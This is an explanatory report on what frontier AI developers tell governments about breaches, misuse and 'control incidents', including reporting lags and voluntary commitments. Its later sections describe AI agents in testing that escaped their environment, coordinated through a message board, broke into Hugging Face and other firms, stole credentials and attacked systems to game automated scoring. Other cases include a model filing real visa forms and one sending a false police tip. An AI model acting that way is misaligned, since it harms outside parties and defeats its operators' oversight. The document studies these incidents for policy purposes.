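# What frontier AI developers tell governments about breaches, misuse and safety failures

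## What a developer can tell a government, and through which channels

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some laws define them by numerical thresholds. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York's statute applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

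Frontier AI developers run the models, keep the logs and hold the customer accounts, so they are often the first to know when something goes wrong, and sometimes the only ones who could know. Governments therefore depend on what developers tell them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's law as an attempt to get evidence about AI risks from the firms that hold much of the technical expertise. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US rule requiring a developer to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour, or an alarming new capability, before it has caused concrete harm.

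### Five kinds of information

An intrusion occurs when an outsider or a disloyal employee gains unauthorized access to a developer's source code, internal messages, customer data or model weights (the files that hold what the model has learned). The 2023 breach of an internal OpenAI forum is an example. Existing law handles intrusions fairly well, because stealing data from an AI company is much like stealing it from anyone else, and all fifty US states have data-breach laws.

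A hacker, a fraudster or a propaganda office can misuse a model by opening an account, without breaching the developer's own systems. The developer can see the account and the requests, but the victim may not know that a model was involved.

An unauthorised model action occurs when a developer's own model, in training, testing or use, does something its operators did not permit and reaches systems it should not reach. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026.

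That October, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave such events an official name, "control incidents". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. If an outsider plants hostile instructions in text that the agent reads (a "prompt injection"), the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the event falls outside their definition. The definition is otherwise broad and includes acts that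 affect nobody outside the developer.

Testing can reveal weaknesses before they lead to an incident. A tester may find that a model can give real help with a weapon, or that a patient user can get past its safeguards. This is the information a government could do most with in advance, but it is also the information it has the least legal claim to. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may not have to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or sector-specific rule. The October guidance adds the "near-miss", an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. Hoefer argues for collecting near-misses because many of them together can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, which a single accident cannot.

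Finally, a developer can complain of wrongdoing by rivals, chiefly distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, here without the owner's permission) and the smuggling of advanced chips. It has reason to be more forthcoming about a foreign competitor's copying than about its own escaped agent, because reporting the copying is more likely to win it sympathy, while reporting the escape can drive away customers and invite lawsuits.

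One event can belong to several of these kinds. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was an unauthorised model action for OpenAI and an intrusion for Hugging Face, and the hole in the test environment was a weakness that OpenAI's own agents found. The classification matters because different offices take different kinds of report.

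### Who can receive it

Police forces and the FBI take reports of crimes and of people in danger. Unlike the other bodies on this list, they can investigate crimes and make arrests, but they are not specifically tasked with studying AI. From January 2027, New York will require developers to warn an authority such as the police within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and to report it separately to the state.

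CISA helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) sets out a voluntary reporting channel, by web form or email. The checklist for senders includes how the attack was discovered, which model and version it affected, who the victims were, and the text of the hostile prompt. CISA said a 2015 statute exempted qualifying information from freedom-of-information requests, barred regulators from using it for enforcement, and let senders share it without waiving legal privilege. But those protections covered only "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, and CISA put AI safety topics, meaning risks to life, health, property or the environment, outside the playbook's scope. The channel was therefore suited to reporting a stolen password, but not a model's unexpected ability in biology.

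That second kind of finding goes more naturally to the testing institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, and NIST (2026) describes its job as facilitating testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems. The founding mission of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, as quoted by Out-Law News. Both institutes examine models themselves, so they can learn things the developer missed, but neither licenses models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to build a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order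 rules out reading this as a mandatory permit. Recent federal documents refer to CAISI as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because another order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Other offices receive reports because a statute names them. In California, that office is the emergency-management agency, Cal OES. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page hosts a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and where developers file periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of models. New York's equivalent is DIGIT, an office in its Department of Financial Services. In Brussels, the EU AI Office will receive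 reports under the EU's AI Act. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act lets European authorities share information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. They are less happy with the American side, where some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about internal use. A finding important to national security could therefore end up with a state office that can do little about it.

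Developers inform legislators through looser channels, in letters, briefings and testimony, often after the press has reported the story. Legislators can respond by holding hearings and writing laws.

The government of the country where the harm occurred is in the weakest position. OpenAI, for instance, did not notify Australia about an incident involving one of its agents until weeks after it happened. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Without an established channel, though, a foreign ministry or health agency may first have to work out which American company to contact.

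Since October 2026 the White House has tried to organize how AI companies report to the federal government. After Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that notification was a national-security obligation for every AI company. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. Days later the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The three agencies' voluntary guidance came out the next day. Under it, developers first meet their legal duties to CISA and law enforcement, then offer details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA.

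### Notification, publication and the time between

A notification is a direct message about an event from a developer to a government body or an affected organisation. A publication is a public statement that officials may read but are not sent. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish between the two, with separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, also distinguishes formal reports of specific incidents from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and officials.

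A developer can give a government details that it leaves out of its public report. In the case of the visa forms, Anthropic told the State Department on a Thursday and published its account on the Friday, without naming the systems its models had touched. The department knew which website was involved, but someone with only the published report did not.

Each case has up to four key dates: the event, its discovery by the developer, the notification and the publication. The discovery lag is the time between the event and its discovery, and the notification lag is the time from discovery until the developer tells the government or organisation concerned. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly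 all of which was discovery lag.

Published figures often combine the time a developer takes to discover an incident with the time it then takes to report it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists three delays: 72 days for the Philadelphia tip, 84 days for OpenAI's notice to Australia, and about four months for Google to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. These aren't comparable because they measure different intervals. The 72 days cover only discovery, the 84 days run from the event to the notification and so include both lags, and the Google figure ends at a confirmation. A single total doesn't show whether a developer was slow to notice an incident or slow to report it, which are different problems.

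Legal deadlines mostly apply to the second lag. New York's 72-hour limit, for example, starts when the company determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one did. A developer with poor monitoring could take months to notice an event and still report it on time.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, before any of these laws existed, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments that the White House had coordinated. OpenAI reprinted the text in *Moving AI governance forward*. The main commitment concerning governments is the second, to "work toward" information sharing on trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards.

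The text under that heading is weaker than the heading suggests. The companies undertook to set up or join a forum for shared standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, and the companies will engage closely with governments "as appropriate". The text names no agency, sets no deadline and does not list which events should be reported. The White House fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, describes a firmer commitment to share information with governments than the one the companies signed.

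The sixth item commits companies to publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluations where disclosing them is responsible. At first, it covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The third item commits companies to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders, but not to tell anyone if that protection fails.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compared new models with each company's own best model instead of the industry's. It also made sharing through the forum subject to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. This restricts reports on misuse, where the useful part is often who the customer was and what they asked for.

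The Seoul commitments of May 2024 brought in companies from more countries. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and xAI, which had not signed the White House text. Under paragraph VII, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies are to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage severe risks, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. If they cannot publish something, they "should still share" it with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

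This goes further than the White House text in one respect, because it treats confidentiality as a reason to tell a government privately rather than to tell nobody. But it covers risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards, and does not expressly cover break-ins or escaped agents. It also left largely open how much to share and when. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) is devoted to that question. The signatories defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that is the United States, so the Seoul text does not promise Australia any information when an American company's agent is found in its systems.

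*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation, so a company with that score may still have acted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Companies had not promised to publish proof, except under the sixth commitment, and they may not be free to reveal what they have shared with a government. The study is therefore good evidence of what companies published but weak evidence of what they told governments. Wang and colleagues also criticise the White House for setting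 up no mechanism to check whether companies kept the commitments, and that criticism is harder to answer.

### Events that nobody disclosed

All evidence on this subject is limited because nobody can count events that were never disclosed, and the disclosed events are not a random sample of those that happened. The TechRadar piece counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. It puts the likely number above 80, based on the writer's own tally of company reports and documented instances. He sells security services and does not give his counting rules there, so the 80 is a rough figure.

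The bias is predictable in some ways. Incidents that affect an outsider are more likely to become known, because the victim can disclose them. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. When a developer finds a weakness in its own laboratory, there is no outside victim to disclose it. Developers that search their logs carefully will also have more to disclose, so a long list of incidents may reflect good monitoring as much as bad models. Arnold and Llerena worry that this gives companies an incentive to stay silent, since those that volunteer information draw more scrutiny.

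A confidential report to California's portal leaves no public trace unless someone releases it, so the lack of a public record does not prove that the government was uninformed. Researchers can measure a discovery lag only after someone discovers the event, so any average leaves out the longest lags, and the count of events for the last months of 2026 is probably still too low.

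## Intrusions into the developers' own systems

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology. The company told its staff and board but no law-enforcement agency, and the public learned of the breach only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. The executives' reasons for keeping quiet can be tested against a handful of other intrusions, some of which developers reported to the police or the public.

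### The breach of OpenAI's forum

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reprints the Times report, which relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. They said the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest work, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and houses its AI.

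Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and they also informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not consider the breach a national-security matter because they believed the hacker was a private individual with "no known ties" to any foreign state. The company did not inform the FBI or any other law-enforcement body.

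OpenAI later confirmed part of this on the record. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a spokesperson saying the company had told its board and employees and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". The spokesperson did not mention the FBI or the hacker's identity, so the public knows of the executives' reasoning only through the two anonymous sources.

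The company broke no promise by staying silent. The White House commitments came three months after the all-hands meeting and did not require companies to report a theft. The AI-specific reporting laws, which would determine whether such a breach is reportable today, did not exist yet. State data-breach laws mainly protect personal information, and the breach involved no customer data, so the most obvious legal duty probably did not apply either.

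### Aschenbrenner's memo

Some employees feared that if one hacker could do this, so could China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had dismissed him for alleged leaking, and that it was unclear what he had leaked.

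Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive reference. When he pressed the company to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He put more weight on the security memo. He said that human resources gave him a formal warning after he shared it with board members, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

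OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told the Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that the company did not respond to a request for comment on his interview. An outsider can't do much to settle the dispute, since both versions come from the parties to it.

The dates matter more here than the firing. Aschenbrenner said that he wrote the memo, that "a major security incident" followed a few weeks later, and that the incident prompted him to take the memo to the board. The Times treated his remark as an allusion to the forum breach, but OpenAI says it dealt with that breach and told the board about it before he joined. According to a footnote in Patel's transcript, an item once linked at that point in the interview was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. If OpenAI's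 dates are right, he meant a different incident, which neither he nor OpenAI has identified.

### Could OpenAI know who the hacker was?

Of the executives' two reasons, the one about customer data is relevant to telling the public but has little to do with telling the FBI, which a company can do privately. The decision not to call the FBI therefore depended on OpenAI being right in its belief that the hacker was a private individual, and the hacker presumably did not want to be identified.

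"No known ties" to a foreign government means that the company had found none so far. A company can search its own logs and question its own staff, but it cannot get a search warrant for a stranger's home, laptop or email account. Google's experience with Linwei Ding, a software engineer it hired in 2019, shows how much a capable company can find out without a warrant.

This chronology comes from the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). In May 2022 Ding began copying confidential Google files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting them to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He uploaded more than 500 files over the following year. Google noticed only when he uploaded more files in December 2023. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work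 and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted everything.

He had not mentioned the earlier files. He also had not mentioned that one Chinese AI company had offered him the post of chief technology officer, or that he had founded and was running another. Six days after signing the affidavit, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. On 29 December, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning his badge for him at the office door on days when he was in China.

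Google was investigating an employee, so it had his badge records and company laptop, and its investigator could question him directly. It still took three weeks after finding the suspicious uploads to discover his foreign tie. OpenAI was dealing with an outsider. Its executives may have had good evidence that the hacker was acting alone, and nothing public contradicts them, but they haven't explained what it was. Even if they were right, a private hacker can sell or pass on what he takes.

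OpenAI's better argument is that the stolen material wasn't very dangerous. The Times itself wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that current AI technology was a significant national-security risk. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the paper that the theft of her own company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. This is a fair point about what someone could do with a model of that period, but a weaker one about design secrets, whose value to a competitor doesn't depend on whether the current model is dangerous. Ding, too, stole design information, about chips and the software that runs data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Forum posts are presumably less useful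 than specifications, but only OpenAI could judge how much less.

### What a report would have cost

The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) quotes a Google spokesman saying that the company "quickly referred the case to law enforcement" after its investigation. He gave no date, but the FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. If Google contacted the FBI only after its discovery of 29 December, it did so within eight days. About nineteen months passed between the first upload and Google's discovery of the 2022 and 2023 files.

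The indictment became public in March 2024, revealing the badge trick and the year of uploads that Google had missed. An eleven-day trial followed later. The case embarrassed Google but exposed little of the stolen material, because prosecutors described the files only in general terms, such as specifications for a particular version of Google's chips. The FBI also helped Google by seizing Ding's devices before he could leave the country, which the company could not have done alone.

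OpenAI might have gained less from telling the FBI. The FBI might never have found the hacker, and then there would have been no trial and little publicity. Reporting the breach would probably have taken up lawyers' time, led investigators to ask for access to internal systems, and risked a leak. Those burdens mattered for a company that had just released GPT-4, though they look modest beside the possible benefit of learning who had the material. The story came out anyway, fifteen months after the all-hands meeting, together with a former employee's complaints.

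### The phishing attempt on OpenAI's staff

Three months after the Times story, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed another attack on itself. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a suspected China-based group that emailed some OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment, "some problems.zip", would have displayed a list of ChatGPT error messages while installing a program in the background that let the attackers run commands, take screenshots and copy files.

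OpenAI was warned about the emails in May 2024 by an outside source it considered credible, whose own security team had seen them. OpenAI contacted the targeted employees and found that its filters had stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes. The attackers had also written to personal addresses, but OpenAI is less specific about what happened to those messages. While tracing the group's infrastructure, OpenAI found and banned ChatGPT accounts that the group seemed to be using for hacking research.

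*OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) dates the public disclosure to 9 October, about five months after the tip. OpenAI credits "industry partners" for their help but does not mention notifying any government, even though the same group was sending phishing emails to governments around the world. OpenAI may have told some of them privately, but the public evidence shows only its published disclosure and information passing between companies.

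OpenAI needed another organization's security team to notice the emails and an outside assessment to link the ChatGPT accounts to a known group. The attacker looked like an ordinary customer but had apparent ties to China. This is a reason to want a second opinion on the hacker behind the 2023 forum breach, and the FBI could have given one, though the case doesn't show that the executives misjudged that hacker.

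### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A handful of people in a private online forum were using it without authorization the same day. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, according to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview*.

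One member of the group worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic's and had credentials. The group found the model by guessing its online address. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the group based its guess on the naming formats of Anthropic's earlier models, which it knew from a recent hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. The hackers reportedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, and Meta paused its contracts with the company afterwards. Data stolen from one outside supplier thus helped the group get in through another.

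Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the company had no indication of activity beyond the vendor. Anthropic's wording suggests that it may have learned of the access from the press, but it could have known earlier, so outsiders can't determine how long it took to discover the access. The event was two weeks old when it became public. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that the group still had access.

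Anthropic's statement did not say whether it had notified a government agency, and the press accounts don't mention it doing so. Federal officials had already raised concerns about Mythos falling into the wrong hands, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Six months later, Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency about problems with its own models' behaviour on government websites.

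The group reportedly avoided hacking and asked the model for harmless things such as simple websites, perhaps to escape notice. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He was guessing and offered no evidence. But the case undermines the idea that private individuals are a minor threat, because these intruders were apparently hobbyists and had access for two weeks to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

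In an earlier leak, which involved no intruder, Fortune learned that Mythos existed because Anthropic had left details about the model in a publicly accessible database.

### Reported and unreported intrusions

| Intrusion | Whom the company is known to have told | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by a Google engineer, from May 2022 | Law enforcement, apparently by 6 January 2024 | Indictment, March 2024 |
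| OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | Staff and board, by April 2023 | New York Times, July 2024 |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, known by May 2024 | The targeted employees | OpenAI, October 2024 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No one named | Bloomberg, 21 April 2026 |

Only the Ding case includes a confirmed report to a government. The phishing attempt, which failed, is the only case that the company itself brought to public attention. Journalists were the first to tell the public about the two cases in which outsiders gained access.

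Both cases that companies volunteered had a link to China, which fits OpenAI's stated view that a foreign tie makes an intrusion a matter for the government. Google's conduct also fits that view. On 8 December 2023 Google knew that Ding, one of its engineers, had moved files to a personal account, and it settled for a signed promise. The indictment records no FBI involvement until after Google had learned about his company in China. If Google referred the case only then, it had at first handled the matter internally, much as OpenAI did. But by that point Ding had also resigned and Google had found hundreds more files, so the foreign tie wasn't the only thing that had changed.

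Four cases, from three companies over four years, are too few to show which differences between them decided whether a company disclosed an intrusion. For example, Ding was an insider with a known address, so the police could act. The phishing story reflected well on OpenAI's defences, whereas the forum breach did not. The table also leaves out any intrusion that a company kept to itself, and the incident that Aschenbrenner described may be one of those.

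## Models that broke into companies during testing

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI took another four days to work out that the attack had come from its own models. Anthropic then searched its test records and found that its models had broken into companies too. The developers couldn't have told governments about these break-ins before noticing them, but OpenAI's staff had been noticing related behaviour since May.

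### What OpenAI saw from May to early July

The fullest chronology is in the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. On 12 May, an agent in training that lacked a file for its task left a note on an internal server that supplies software to test environments: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way from that server to the open internet. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team observed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

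Also on 26 May, other agents created a repository and small applications on Hugging Face's platform, using login tokens that Hugging Face customers had exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, which happened more than six weeks later. In its account of 26 May, OpenAI does not mention any warning to Hugging Face or say whether the team that saw the internet access knew where the agents had gone.

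A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. By then agents had administrator rights on the server, and late on 4 July their activity caused an outage. Responders investigated again the next day, found the compromise, took the server offline and began closing the routes they knew about. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software, on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests the next day.

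According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at that point. The company's responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The information had not been passed far enough within the company for anyone to consider whether a government should have it.

Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* highlights the company's admission that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Staff had some reason to let the tests continue. Hacking is expected in a hacking test, and OpenAI runs several tests at once, which produce more data than employees can easily follow, according to people familiar with its methods cited in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). These reasons explain the decision of 27 June better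 than the decision to resume on 7 July, when responders had just found agents in control of a server.

### The break-in and how OpenAI traced it to itself

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and stayed until 13 July, taking credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They identified about 1,200 agents and about 70,000 messages on the message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

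Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Within three days of the last activity, it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which said the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier developer, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

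OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged agents attacking OpenAI's own network, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably one, and told the public on 21 July.

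OpenAI therefore discovered the break-in nine days after it began and notified Hugging Face less than a day later. Hugging Face deserves much of the credit for the attribution. OpenAI's alarm concerned its own network, and the company connected it to the public disclosure by comparing credentials with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had the server name and might eventually have made the connection itself.

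### What the authorities heard

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI alerted the company. If so, the FBI knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, but had no named suspect. Hugging Face has referred only to "law enforcement agencies". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI came forward.

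It is harder to establish what OpenAI told the US government. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities and had been transparent with them. It also cites an anonymous source who said OpenAI had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed, but it does not say who briefed him or when.

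In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities about the incident. The FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the Office of the National Cyber Director had replied by publication. The section on the initial response in OpenAI's August report names its lawyers' consultants, the two research groups, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no government body.

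OpenAI most likely told some part of the US government something between 20 and 23 July. No public source gives the day, the agency or the content. No public source shows OpenAI telling a government about the May and June activity before the break-in, either.

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, found no federal duty to report incidents with internal models, and Arnold and Llerena say the state laws arguably did not cover this one. The Trump administration's new framework for advanced models has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that happen before a model's release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

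Congress seems to have been relying largely on press reports. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's statement, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked the company for a briefing. Their letter, posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites OpenAI's blog, Reuters, WIRED and Business Insider in its footnotes.

### How OpenAI's account changed

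OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" in its statement of 21 July and described a partnership with Hugging Face to address it. The statement gave no date for the escape, the break-in or the discovery. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called this a masterclass in branding on LinkedIn, because Hugging Face had caught an intruder that turned out to be OpenAI.

On 25 July, Reuters cited people familiar with the investigation in reporting an attempted escape around 9 July, a break-in from 11 to 13 July, and clues in OpenAI's logs on the weekend of 18 to 19 July. A spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. OpenAI's August chronology puts the first internet access a day earlier, on 8 July, but otherwise closely matches Reuters' dates.

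On 28 July OpenAI said that the more capable of the two models, which it had previously called a "pre-release" model, was a research prototype never intended for release. It added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This mattered commercially because OpenAI was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) notes. The August report supports OpenAI's revised account but adds that on 19 July another internal model had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own server. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, though OpenAI stressed that the later stages of their training had differed.

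The same July update disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. Also on 28 July, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, confirmed that the agents had hacked an asset belonging to one of its customers. Modal's platform was not breached. OpenAI has withheld the name of another affected service from its report.

The explanation for the attack also changed. OpenAI first said that its models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce an answer to any task within hours of finding each other on the message board. By their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

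Most of these revisions are normal for an investigation in progress, and it would be unfair to treat each one as something OpenAI had hidden. But the July statement gave the impression that the trouble began with one escape that month. Someone at OpenAI had already seen the forbidden internet access in May, and others there had dealt with a compromised server two weeks before the statement.

Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction from late July with OpenAI's accompanying update of seven bullet points. OpenAI published 37 pages on 26 August. METR and Redwood published 91 pages the same day, but their terms limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini points out that OpenAI still had not released the instructions it gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how far OpenAI's prompt encouraged the behaviour.

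### Anthropic's search of its old tests

After reading OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs of its hacking tests. On 30 July it announced that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that the earliest breach happened in April, and that Anthropic discovered the breaches only in the week before the announcement. In one case the model stole credentials and a database of production data. In another it distributed malicious software and used it to steal credentials. Anthropic did not name the organisations.

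An error in the setup had left these models connected to the internet, so they did not have to escape as OpenAI's did. Claude mistakenly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the models got in through weak security, not newly discovered flaws.

Anthropic's count of three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, missed a fourth case from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records because there were so many of them and it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that staff found the missing runs in August while preparing records to share with METR. In the fourth case, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in the test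 setup prevented this. It then took over an outside party's machine and continued collecting credentials and changing settings until its computing allowance ran out.

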